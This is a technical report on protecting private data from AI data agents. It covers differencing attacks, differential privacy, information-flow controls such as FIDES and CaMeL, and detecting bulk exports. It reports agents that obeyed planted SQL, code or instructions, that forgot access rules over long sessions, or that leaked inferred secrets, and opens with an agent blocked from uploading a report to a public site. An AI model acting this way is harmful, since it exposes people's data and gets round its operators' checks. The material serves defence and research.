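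The action was dangerous because the agent tried to put the report on a site that anyone could read instead of an internal drive. An automated check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. Anthropic does not say how sensitive the report was or mention any hostile instructions. Publishing it elsewhere would have solved the problem of where to put the file, much as an agent whose login fails may look for another credential. Narrower read access would not have helped if the agent needed the report for its work, and a filter on search queries would not have examined the upload.

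## Rebuilding protected records from permitted queries

If an agent receives only totals, it can't forward a customer's name and address, but the totals can still reveal individual records. AWS's *Considerations and limitations*, a guide to its Clean Rooms service for analysing shared data, gives an example with salaries. A sales department's salaries total 1,000,000, and the total without Jane's is 950,000. Each figure covers many people, but subtracting one from the other shows that Jane earns 50,000. This is a differencing attack, in which someone compares two permitted answers that differ by a single record.

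A filter on job title, postcode or start date works as well as naming Jane if it excludes only her. Comparing the same count at different times can also expose one person's data. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes an employer that regularly receives the number of staff being treated for cancer. If the number rises on the day an employee takes off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess that the employee is being treated for cancer.

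Averages can also reveal individual records. Suppose a store manager at the retailer may see average pay but not individual salaries. In March the store has 20 staff who earn 30,000 on average, or 600,000 in total. In April one person joins and the average rises to 30,500, or 640,500 in total for 21 staff. If nobody else's pay changed, the newcomer earns 40,500. The manager has only made the same permitted query twice, and an agent comparing the two months could work out the salary without anyone intending it.

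### Attacks on six data agents

In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents that query databases give away protected records. They considered attacks by outsiders who can get text into the data and by staff who can ask the agent questions. Neither could change the model, the software or the database's rules.

The researchers tested four open-source systems (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial ones, Databricks' Genie Code and the conversational agent in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. They devised 14 attack techniques and wrote 25 inputs for each by applying five templates to five databases, for a total of 350 inputs. Five systems received all 350, while BigQuery received 275 because it runs only SQL, the standard database language. The researchers then repeated the 350 inputs on DB-GPT with three other models,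 which brought the total to 3,075 tests.

The definition of success depended on the attacker's goal. An attempt to make the agent break its rules succeeded if it had any unauthorised effect. An attempt to mislead the agent succeeded if the agent's answer came within 10% of the figure the attacker wanted. An attempt to waste resources succeeded if the agent used more than five times the tokens or time of a comparable harmless request.

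The study counted reconstructing protected records as rule-breaking and tested it in two ways. In one, the user chose each query and combined the answers. In the other, the user gave the agent a single broad objective, and the agent planned the queries and combined the results. The table shows success rates for these and the other rule-breaking attacks. All four models ran inside DB-GPT.

| Attack | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Databricks | BigQuery |
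|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, with queries chosen by the user | 16% | 28% | 32% | 44% | 0% | 12% |
| Reconstruction, with queries planned by the agent | 8% | 8% | 4% | 40% | 4% | 12% |
| SQL planted in cells or column comments | 44% | 48% | 24% | 24% | 0% | 24% |
| Program code planted in the data | 48% | 16% | 44% | 68% | 0% | Not tested |
| False claims about access rights planted in the data | 0% | 16% | 4% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
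| Rules forgotten in a long session | 12% | 12% | 28% | 44% | 0% | 24% |

With three of the four models, reconstruction worked much less often when the agent planned it than when the user did. A model that plans the whole task has information about what the queries are for, which may make it more likely to refuse. When the user plans, the model receives one harmless question at a time. If this explanation is right, better-behaved models will be less effective at stopping a patient user than at stopping an agent with a carelessly written objective. The makers of all four models have since released newer ones.

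Each percentage is based on only 25 attempts, so 4% is a single success. The 0% for Databricks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%. An attempt counts as a success whether it recovers one value or a thousand, so the figures don't show how much data an attacker would get.

Wang and colleagues could not compute their underlying measures for the commercial services, Databricks and BigQuery, which do not expose the necessary records of each run. They define success by those measures, so it is unclear how they judged it on these services. They also used the services' default governance settings. BigQuery offers some of the defences described below, but the data's owner has to set them up, so its 12% result was probably obtained without them.

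### Planted cells and forgotten rules

The attacks through planted text matter for a data lake because outsiders write some of its contents. In one of the study's examples, an agent reconciling quarterly figures reads a note in a table cell with an instruction to export the customer contact list as well. The retailer's returns table probably has a column for customers' comments, which would let anyone who returns an item write to it.

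Planted code was the most effective rule-breaking technique on the open-source systems. The damage depended on where the code ran. DB-GPT ran it in a sandbox, and no attack there reached the host computer. On DataInterpreter, 9.3% of the rule-breaking attempts reached the host or went beyond the authorised workspace. DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database, so it looked fairly safe on most other measures.

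Forgetting can occur when a company gives the agent its rules as text at the start of a session. As query results fill the model's context, the rules lose their influence. In the study's example, an agent refuses to show individual tax records, answers a long series of harmless requests, and then shows the records. This worked in up to 64% of attempts on the open-source systems but never on Databricks, where the agent often cited a policy when it refused. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the rules prominent in the model's context throughout the session. A rule that the database enforces would be safer still, because the length of the conversation can't affect it.

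Databricks was far better at resisting rule-breaking than false information. When an attacker's document contradicted the company's own data or policies, the agent reached the attacker's answer in 80% of attempts on Databricks and 84–88% on BigQuery. One such document contained an instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5. Attempts to waste resources succeeded 24–80% of the time on Databricks and 0–16% on BigQuery. In the worst case on an open-source system, a request made LAMBDA join two tables of 13.8 million rows each, and it stopped responding for 30 minutes. These attacks don't take data out of the company, but they could make the answer about returns wrong or stop the agent from giving one.

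### Minimum group sizes

A database can withhold results for groups below a certain size. According to Snowflake's *Aggregation policies*, once an owner sets a minimum, every query must return aggregates such as counts or averages, and the database merges smaller groups into an unlabelled remainder.

In Snowflake's example, a table lists three mountains in New Hampshire, two in Vermont and one in Massachusetts, and the minimum group size is three. A query for average height by state returns 4,435 for New Hampshire and 3,543 for an unnamed group containing the other three mountains. This hides the Massachusetts mountain's height from someone who knows nothing else. But someone who knows the two Vermont heights, 4,395 and 4,229, can multiply 3,543 by three and subtract both heights to get 2,005, close to the true height of 2,006.

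Differencing defeats the rule more directly, because the sales department is large enough with or without Jane. Differencing attacks depend on filters, which Snowflake generally doesn't restrict. Snowflake acknowledges that someone could work out an individual value with enough queries, and recommends these policies mainly for partners the data owner already trusts.

Several details can weaken the protection further:

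- A minimum of five rows does not mean five people. One customer with six orders satisfies it, unless the owner tells the database which column identifies a person.
- If the owner applies the policy to a view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table, the table underneath stays unrestricted. An agent that can open that table can ignore the policy.
- In AWS Clean Rooms, the minimum doesn't apply to simple counts over one table, such as the number of staff in treatment in Steinke's example.

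Some systems therefore compare answers with one another. Google's *Privacy checks* says that its advertising data service uses "difference checks", which compare a new result with the user's earlier ones and compare rows within the new result. These checks address differencing itself, but changes in the underlying data can also trigger them. The retailer's returns table changes every day, so an agent that reruns a monthly comparison might often cause false alarms.

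### Query budgets

A query budget limits how often anyone can analyse a dataset. AWS (2025) added budgets to Clean Rooms that refresh daily, weekly or monthly, as well as lifetime budgets that don't refresh. Once users have used up a budget, the system blocks further analyses until the budget refreshes, though the owner can reset or change it at any time. Google's *Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub* describes a slightly different budget, which limits how many times a user can access the same piece of data.

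Query budgets limit the scale of an attack but can't protect one chosen person, because differencing needs only two queries. With a budget of 100 queries a month, a user could ask for one overall total and then for 99 totals that each leave out a different employee. This would reveal 99 salaries a month, or almost 1,200 over a year.

A tighter budget would also stop legitimate research. An agent that investigates returns by region, month, product and courier could use 100 queries on one question. These count the same against the budget as a series of queries that each exclude one more person, because the budget limits only the number of queries, not what they reveal.

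### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about what answers can reveal, measures exposure more precisely. The database adds random noise to each answer, so any given answer is almost equally likely with or without any one person's data.

Let *x* and *x*′ be two versions of a dataset that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the program that returns noisy answers. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every possible answer *y*:

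e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(*x*) = *y*] / Pr[M(*x*′) = *y*] ≤ e^ε

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how strongly an answer can favour one version over the other. Smaller values give more privacy but need more noise. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a particular customer has returned something. The answers can raise this to at most 62% if ε is 0.5, and to at most 99.995% if ε is 10.

Losses add up. If a database answers *k* queries with independent noise and the *j*th has a privacy loss of ε*ⱼ*, Steinke shows that all the answers together satisfy differential privacy with:

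ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε*ₖ*

The database can therefore treat ε as a budget and refuse any query that would exceed it. Google Cloud's *Restrict data access using analysis rules* gives a BigQuery example with a budget of 25.6 and queries that each use 10. The first two queries run, but the database blocks the third because it would bring the total to 30. Google Cloud notes that these values are very high because the example table is tiny, and that real ones should be much smaller. Without a budget, a user could repeat one query many times and average the results until the noise cancelled out.

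Suppose 1,040 of the retailer's customers returned something last month. A user asks for this number and then for the same number without one particular customer. The exact answers, 1,040 and 1,039, would reveal that the customer returned something. To protect the customer, the retailer allows a total ε of 0.5 and uses 0.25 for each query. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the database adds noise, usually close to zero, from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/0.25 = 4. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is √2 × 4, or about 5.7, so each answer is still accurate to around half a percent. But the difference between the two answers has a standard deviation of 8, which hides the true difference of 1.

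The same budget would be too small for a long investigation. If the agent needs 100 counts, each gets only 0.005. The noise then has a scale of 200 and a standard deviation of about 283, which is 27% of the true count. Steinke proves that the noise can't be any smaller in the worst case if the guarantee has to hold for every possible answer. If the retailer accepts a tiny probability that the guarantee fails, such as one in a million, the noise only needs to grow roughly with the square root of the number of queries. Apart from constant factors, 100 queries would then need about ten times as much noise as one query, instead of 100 times as much.

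Totals of money need more noise than counts because one person can change them by more. To protect Jane's salary, the database would first have to set a maximum for any salary, say 100,000. With an ε of 0.25 per query, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 566,000, more than half the department's total of 1,000,000. In a company with 20,000 staff and a payroll of 600 million, the same noise would be only about 0.1% of the total. Differential privacy therefore suits questions about large groups, such as returns across a region, much better than questions about one store.

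NIST, the US standards agency, calls differential privacy a relatively mature technology, and the US Census Bureau has used it. But NIST warns that a lack of standards makes it harder to use effectively. A vendor can truthfully advertise differential privacy even when ε is too large to provide meaningful protection, so a buyer has to ask for the value of ε.

### Research that needs individual rows

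Totals can't usefully answer some questions. If customers are returning the retailer's shoes because the glue fails in wet weather, the evidence may be in a few dozen customer comments. Minimum group sizes would hide those comments, and under differential privacy Snowflake blocks all queries for individual rows. A query budget would let the agent read the comments, but one permitted query might return the whole table.

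Granting access in stages could limit the agent to the masked comments for one batch. This does not mathematically guarantee the writers' privacy, and a comment can identify its writer even without a name. The retailer would also have to count those rows as disclosed when deciding which further totals to release, because anyone who has seen them can subtract them from a total.

A research session may include a noisy count, a document search and a decision to grant access to some rows. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that no existing framework combines the protections on such steps into a guarantee for the whole session. They also argue that the privacy budget has to cover the session, since an agent sends many queries to answer one question.

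### Users and agents that combine answers

A limit on each user's queries fails if users share what they learn. One manager can ask for the sales department's total, another can ask for the total without Jane, and together they can subtract to get Jane's figure. A difference check limited to each user's own history would miss this. The same could happen unintentionally if a research agent divides its work among parallel agents and merges their findings.

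AWS advises companies to assume that the person running queries and the other companies supplying data are working together to extract individual records. Differential privacy handles this better than the other two defences because privacy losses add up in a known way, even if nobody coordinates the queries. Someone still has to calculate the total, but Snowflake tallies losses separately for each customer account that uses shared data, according to its *Working with privacy budgets*. If two companies each have a budget of 0.5 and pool their answers, the true limit is 1. If the retailer gave each of its forty managers a separate budget of 0.5, the combined limit would be 20, which would make the guarantee practically meaningless.

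A single privacy budget for all managers would limit their combined loss, but one busy manager could use it up and leave the others without answers. If the agent sends every manager's queries through one shared account, the database can count their total loss but can't limit each manager separately. People can still use earlier answers after the budget resets each month, so if the records haven't changed, last month's losses still count towards what someone can work out today.

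### Conclusions drawn from several tools

Database defences can't prevent an agent from combining facts held in different systems. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. It concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and includes this in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

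Without being attacked, the assistant combined information from several tools, inferred the secret, and wrote it down for someone who should not have seen it. Minimum group sizes would not help because all the information concerns one person, and adding noise to a calendar entry would make it useless. Leakage through web searches is a different risk, because there an outsider draws the conclusion by piecing together the agent's queries.

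Qiao and colleagues built TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 invented cases, to measure this. Each case has to meet three conditions:

- The conclusion is sensitive, and the task doesn't require the agent to state it.
- No single tool's output is enough to support the conclusion.
- Two or more outputs together are enough.

In each case, the model receives a request and descriptions of six tools, and chooses which to use. It then gets stored outputs from those tools and writes its answer. Two to five of the tools are essential, and each of these supplies both information the task needs and a fragment of the secret. A leak occurs if the final answer states or clearly implies the sensitive conclusion.

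Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and leaked the conclusion in 88.6%. Leakage rose from 78.7% on tasks that needed two tools to 93.4% on tasks that needed five. The models usually leaked by disclosing too much after doing what the user asked, not by choosing the wrong tools or misunderstanding the task.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers designed every case so that the information needed for the task would also reveal a secret. Some of the secrets are obscure. In one published case, the agent must check whether two records belong to the same support workflow, and the sensitive conclusion is that a person "has packet addressing signals in a network communication trace". An answer that explains why the records match can easily count as a leak. Language models judged the answers, although human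 reviewers agreed with about 90% of the judgments they checked.

Four of the models could reason at length before answering, and turning this on reduced their average leakage from 89.4% to 81.4%. Telling them to include only what the task required reduced leakage further, to 69.8%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 97.9% to 94.2%. With reasoning off, the same instruction made little difference. In 11% of cases, the model's written reasoning contained the secret conclusion although its final answer did not, so a company that logs this reasoning may store secrets the user never saw.

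In a separate test of 500 cases on Qwen3-32B, an open model run with reasoning off, training reduced leakage more than instructions did. Qiao and colleagues trained the model on examples of safe, complete answers and then to prefer these over flawed ones. Leakage fell from 78.4% to 64.8%, compared with 74.0% for the best instruction, and the model still completed 97.4% of the tasks. Almost two thirds of its answers still revealed the secret, so the retailer could not rely on such training to keep secrets out of reports by an agent with access to staff calendars, expenses and messages.

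## Controlling where data may go after it is read

The assistant that put an employee's job search into an expense report had permission to read every source it used. The harm came from sending the conclusion to the employee's manager. Ordinary access control would not have prevented this, because it restricts which files and tables the agent can open but not what the agent writes afterwards.

Whether the agent may send data depends on who will receive it and what the agent has combined it with. An analyst at the retailer may need customers' addresses to see which courier served them, but that gives a search company no right to receive the addresses. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on real agent products and found that secure information flow had failed in most of them. Lahjouji and Colaco advise a company that can adopt only one advanced protection to choose information-flow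 control, which tracks data as it moves. Of the mechanisms they compared, only this one addressed both inferences drawn across a session and leaks through combined facts.

### How labels work

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a research system from Microsoft. It gives each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and the trust label records whether an outsider could have written it. The system then works as follows:

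1. When a tool returns data, the system attaches the labels. For an email, the permitted readers could be its sender and recipients.
2. Anything derived from the data inherits the strictest labels. If S(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, and the agent makes *z* from *x* and *y*, then S(*z*) = S(*x*) ∩ S(*y*). The result is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are.
3. Whatever the model writes inherits the labels of everything in its context, because the system cannot tell exactly which parts influenced the text.
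4. Before each tool call, an ordinary program compares the labels with the company's rules. If the call would send *z* to a set of recipients R, the program allows it only if R ⊆ S(*z*), meaning that every recipient may read *z*.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol may read a sales file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read a warehouse email. Only Bob and Carol may then receive a summary of both.

A separate rule lets the agent take consequential actions, such as making a payment, only if the decision and its details come from trusted data. This stops planted text from triggering the action. The recipient rule can't do that, but it limits the damage by preventing even a hijacked agent from sending data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

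### The retailer's web search

Suppose only the retailer's 40 store managers may read the orders, returns and products tables, and one of them asks why returns rose. The table below shows how the labels on the agent's context change. FIDES normally treats a user's request as public and trusted.

| Step | Who may receive what the agent writes next | Is the context trusted? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
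| The manager asks the question | Anyone | Yes | None needed |
| The agent searches the web for common causes of returns | Anyone | No, because it has read web pages | Allowed, since it has read nothing private |
| It queries the three tables | The 40 managers | No | Allowed |
| It searches for "footwear returns after changing delivery company" | The 40 managers | No | Blocked, since the search company is not one of the managers |
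| It emails monthly return rates to the manager | The 40 managers | No | Passes the recipient rule but fails the rule on consequential actions |

The system blocks the search, even though it contains no name or figure from the tables, because the model wrote it after reading them. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict method, which identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone. The new response can have a looser label, but the courier search would probably stay blocked because the agent learned of the change from private data.

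The outcome also depends on how the company combines the two rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which builds on FIDES, describes a policy that lets an agent send data if all the recipients may read it *or* if the agent made the decision in a trusted context. The second condition is based on the assumption that a disclosure is intentional if no outsider could have prompted it. If the agent had skipped the first web search and the tables were trusted, this policy would have allowed the courier search, even with "shoe returns 13%" in it. To also prevent leaks that no outsider prompted, the retailer would have to apply the recipient rule to every search.

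The labels also have to be correct. Costa and colleagues give a company database as an example of a confidential but trusted source. But the retailer's returns table contains customers' comments, so at least the comments column needs an untrusted label.

### CaMeL, FIDES and FlowSeal

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, plans the whole task before the agent reads any outside material. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that calls the tools. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values such as an email address. Text planted by an attacker can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the program. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks every tool call against the company's policy.

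Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. With suitable rules, the check could reject a plan that reads customer records and then searches the web, and the model could write a new plan that searches first. Searching first wouldn't help the retailer, whose agent learns about the courier only from the private data.

FIDES plans one step at a time. If a result would tighten the labels on the agent's context, FIDES can store it in a variable, a named container whose contents the planning model can't see. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about its contents. It can also open the variable, but its context then takes on the stricter labels. The agent can therefore follow an unexpected lead, though the stricter labels may limit what it can do afterwards.

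*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a system called FlowSeal to address a different problem, in which attackers talk a personal assistant into revealing private information without planting any instructions. One attacker gives the assistant a page of true and false records about someone and asks it to delete the false ones. The assistant writes nothing private, but the attacker can tell which records are true because they are the ones left on the page.

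FlowSeal keeps a register of private records and their owners, and notes which records the agent has read. A program outside the model intercepts every attempt to write or share. It lets through messages to trusted recipients and blocks messages to barred ones. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the proposed text with the private records and returns only "safe" or "blocked".

The table compares the three systems. CaMeL's task figures come from *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) and its attack result from *SecureClaw* (2026). Both papers and the FIDES tests used AgentDojo.

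| | CaMeL | FIDES | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tracks | The source and permitted readers of every value | The permitted readers and trustworthiness of messages and stored values | Which registered private records the agent has read, and who owns them |
| What it guarantees | Outside text can't add steps to the plan, and every tool call must pass the policy | Private data can't flow directly to a barred recipient | Private content can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model makes a mistake |
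| Attacks or leaks | 0 of 629 attacks succeeded | No attacks succeeded, compared with 152 on a basic agent | 0–3.3% of private items leaked |
| Tasks completed | 77%, compared with 84% without it | About 52%, compared with 82% for a basic agent | 72.4%, compared with 75.9% for the best of five other defences |

The FIDES task figures are averages for GPT-4o across AgentDojo's four settings, weighted by number of tasks. Labels and rules alone cut task completion to about 41%, so hiding data in variables recovered part of the loss.

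### What the guarantees leave out

FIDES blocks direct flows of data but not leaks through the agent's choices. If the agent looks up courier problems only when returns have risen, the search reveals the rise. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean banning almost every public action after the agent had read anything private.

CaMeL tracks some of these indirect flows but misses others. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example in which an account balance determines whether a line of code changes a variable. CaMeL tightens the variable's label only if the line runs. If it doesn't, the variable stays public, although its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also restarts failed programs from outside the part that tracks labels, so an attacker could use repeated failures to learn a secret one bit at a time.

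FlowSeal's guarantee depends on a model's judgement. On the deletion attack, 2.3% of private items leaked under FlowSeal, compared with 75.6% under a defence that relied on written instructions. On an attack that asked the assistant to fill in a shared page, leakage fell from 52.2% to 0.5%. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of scope, so a company would need another defence against it.

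### How much work the systems prevent

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. In SecureClaw's test, an adaptation of CaMeL's published code completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. It completed 37.5% of them with its policy checks on, and 66.7% and 70.8% with them off. The checks blocked every attack in the runs that finished. Some of the variation probably comes from the models and from how well each team described the tools, since CaMeL's planning model needs the format of a result in advance.

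CaMeL reduces task completion less with newer models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a team its own copy of CaMeL and tested five models. Task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They ran CaMeL without any rules on where data could go, so adding rules to keep private data in would reduce task completion further.

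FIDES also did worse in a retest. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that agents completed 33.2% of harmless tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under the paper's own policy, which is based on where data came from. The FIDES result of zero successful attacks also relies on near-perfect labels. Costa and colleagues marked every field used by a benchmark attack as untrusted, but a company labelling its own data lake doesn't know where attacks will appear.

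Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control because they count tasks the unprotected agent finishes even when, in practice, a person would have to approve each step. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, they counted only the tasks that an agent could finish without any approvals. An agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%, while FIDES finished 50.1%. Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, gives the model information about the labels and rules so that the model can account for them when planning. Prudentia finished 59.1%.

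FlowSeal's small loss is also misleading because none of the tasks behind the 72.4% called for private information. When the owner was willing to consent, agents using FlowSeal asked for consent less often and shared only 32.7% of the items they should have, compared with 61–86% under four other defences. In another test, Shim and colleagues replaced the checking model with a rule that always answered "blocked", and the agents completed no tasks.

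None of these tests measures how often a research agent would fail because reading private records had blocked it from searching the web. The FIDES tests, for example, hid data from the planning model only when the data was untrusted, never because it was confidential.

### When labels spread too far

Each new source can shrink the set of permitted readers but never enlarge it. If the retailer's agent reads an email thread open to six warehouse staff and the manager who asked the question, its report can go only to that manager. The other 39 managers can't receive it, even if the agent used nothing from the thread in the report. Strict labels can gradually spread this way until the agent can send almost nothing, which is called label creep.

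Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated multi-agent systems that varied in size, connections and mix of agents. Better design reduced the loss of usefulness from enforcement but couldn't prevent it entirely. They conclude that such systems also need declassification, the deliberate loosening of a label.

**Separate agents.** A company can use one agent for the web and another for private data, much like the two separate runs OpenAI recommends. Web findings can pass to the private agent as untrusted data, but nothing from the private agent can pass to the web agent without a release. The private agent's labels therefore never restrict the web agent.

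Data can still leak when each agent is secured separately. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A planted instruction in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels attached to the data. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0% with the fix. The fix reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

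A summary written by a model inherits all the labels of its sources, so summarising alone doesn't lift the restrictions on the data. Code that the company trusts must release the data and limit what can pass. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes such code for untrusted text. A model may propose a value, such as a date range or a file path, and the code puts it in a standard form, checks it and releases it to one named field, while free text stays restricted.

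The same approach could work for private data. The retailer could approve 16 general search phrases in advance, including one about courier changes, and let the agent choose among them after reading the tables. Each choice would reveal at most four bits, which is a small leak unless the whole secret is a single yes or no, as it may be when the secret is whether a company is planning a takeover.

Endorsement, which means relaxing the trust label, can also allow attacks to succeed. Garby and colleagues let their agent endorse some untrusted data in its plan before it had read any. With Qwen3.7-plus, this raised completion of the banking tasks from 62.5% to 75%. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

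**Release by a person.** Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a whole source, such as an email listing ten jobs, instead of approving ten separate actions. With o4-mini, these endorsements and Prudentia's better planning cut the number of approvals across the benchmark from 36.8 to 19.2, while task completion fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.2%. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately offer no such shortcut for confidential data. A person has to approve each disclosure, because whether it is appropriate depends on the situation.

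*Agent libOS* (2026) limits such an approval to a single use, before a deadline, with the exact content, destination and labels that the person saw. If the retailer's agent added a column of addresses after the manager had approved a table of return rates, the approval would no longer be valid.

### Allowlists and isolated workspaces

Simpler controls restrict where data can go, regardless of what the data is. One is an allowlist of approved destinations. Another is a sandbox, an isolated workspace where the agent can run code with little or no access to outside networks. Neither depends on accurate labels, and together they can stop an agent from copying a customer table to an unknown server.

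Data can still leak through an approved destination. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a company permits email, planted text can still make an agent send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. The list of approved destinations includes the mail server but doesn't cover who receives the message or what it contains. An attacker may also have an account with an approved service, as in the attack on Claude Cowork. Even the right recipient, such as the retailer's shoe supplier, may be entitled to only part of the data. FlowSeal has this weakness too, since it doesn't check what the agent sends to a trusted recipient.

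Rules can be more specific than a list of addresses. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system for agents that operate a web browser. ceLLMate applies its rules to the requests that the browser sends to websites, not to clicks and keystrokes, because a request shows what an action does, while the same click can be harmless or harmful depending on the page. Such a rule could let the retailer's agent look up a parcel on the courier's site but not upload a file there.

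The retailer could combine these controls with labels by recording what data each approved destination may receive. The courier could then get tracking numbers, and the supplier could get its own return rates. The agent could work on full customer records inside an isolated workspace, while a program controlling what leaves the workspace released only totals.

This works only if data keeps its labels inside the workspace. If the agent's code saves customer records to a spreadsheet and the file store drops the labels, the program at the exit can't identify the spreadsheet as private. The safe default is to treat unlabelled data as confidential. In an old data lake, where many files have never had labels, that would block most attempts to send anything until someone had labelled the files.

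## Detecting a bulk export

A company that has never labelled the files in its old data lake can't rely on labels to stop them from leaving, but it can still look for signs of a bulk export. These can appear in the wording of a request, the amount of data a query returns, the destination of the data and the order of the agent's actions. Wording is evidence of intent (what someone wanted the agent to do), while a file in a stranger's storage is evidence of effect (what happened to the data). Intent and effect often don't match, because a requested export may never happen and data can leave without anyone asking for it.

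### The wording of a request

The request comes before the export, so checking the request's wording could in principle give the earliest warning. KQL Search's *Foundry Bulk Data Exfiltration Intent* is a query for Microsoft security logs that David Alonso released in June 2026. It searches the text sent to agents on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building them, for 28 phrases such as "export all", "entire database" and "all customers". Any match produces a medium-severity alert. The query runs hourly and works only if the company records the content of its agents' messages.

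The query matches strings of letters without interpreting them. The table shows how it would treat five requests to the retailer's agent.

| Request | Flagged? | What the agent would return |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all orders from the north came back in May? | Yes, for "all orders" | One percentage |
| Why do people return small orders? | Yes, because "small orders" contains "all orders" | A short explanation |
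| Give me a complete list of our stores | Yes, for "complete list of" | Addresses that are already on the retailer's website |
| Save the customer table as a spreadsheet | No | Every customer's record |
| Why did returns rise in the north? | No | A few totals, or a copy of the whole returns table if the agent chooses to work that way |

Alonso could easily stop the query from matching "small orders". The last request is harder to handle, because its wording is the same whether the agent asks the database for totals or downloads the table and calculates them itself. The query would also miss a request in another language, and would find nothing if a thief bypassed the agent and contacted the database directly.

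Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, treat the text of a request as one of many records. They point out that attackers can disguise words so that a filter misses them but a person can still read them. They recommend also logging the documents an agent retrieves, the output of its tools and how each step feeds the next. Another query in Alonso's collection, KQL Search's *Foundry Sensitive Data In Output*, searches an agent's answers for access keys and card numbers. A match there comes much closer to showing an actual effect, because the agent has already put the data in an answer someone can read.

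### The volume of data

The simplest measure of volume is the number of rows a session returns to the agent. A limit of 10,000 returned rows would flag a copy of the customer table but not a query for monthly return rates, however many orders the database reads to answer it.

A row count takes no account of the size of the table. Two hundred rows are a tiny part of a table of a million customers, but they could be the entire payroll of a small subsidiary. The share of the table corrects for this:

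share = distinct rows returned ÷ rows in the table

The 200 rows are 0.02% of the customer table but 100% of the payroll. An agent that reads a list of 300 stores has also returned 100% of a table, so the share of a table returned is most useful for tables the retailer has marked as sensitive. The retailer must also count distinct rows across sessions, because someone who copied a different 2% of the customer table every working day would have all of it in ten weeks without one unusual day.

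Fixed limits can also apply to the amount of data that leaves. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attack techniques and ways to detect them. Its entry *Suspicious Database Access and Dump Activity Across Environments* (2025) suggests looking for transfers of more than 20 megabytes from an Amazon-hosted database to a public internet address. At 100 bytes per record, 20 megabytes would hold about 200,000 customer records.

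A baseline replaces the fixed limit with a record of past activity. The usual way to measure a departure from it is the z-score:

z = (*x* − μ) / σ

Here *x* is the number of rows in the new session, μ is the average for past sessions and σ is their standard deviation. A common rule is to raise an alert when z is above 3.

Suppose one of the retailer's agents fills a sales dashboard, and its sessions return 10,000 rows on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000. A session that returns 50,000 customer records then has a z-score of (50,000 − 10,000) / 1,000 = 40, far above the threshold of 3. The research agent's sessions also return 10,000 rows on average, but most return far fewer and a few return far more, so the standard deviation is 20,000. For this agent, a session that returns 50,000 records has a z-score of only 2. It would have to return at least 70,000 to reach the threshold.

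One large but legitimate session can hide a later theft. If 29 of the agent's last 30 sessions returned 100 rows each and one returned 50,000, the average is about 1,760 and the standard deviation about 8,960. An export of 25,000 rows is 250 times the usual size, but its z-score is only 2.6. Calculating the score from the logarithms of the row counts, which compares sizes by ratio, raises it to about 4.8. This change takes little effort and improves detection for any agent whose sessions vary this much in size.

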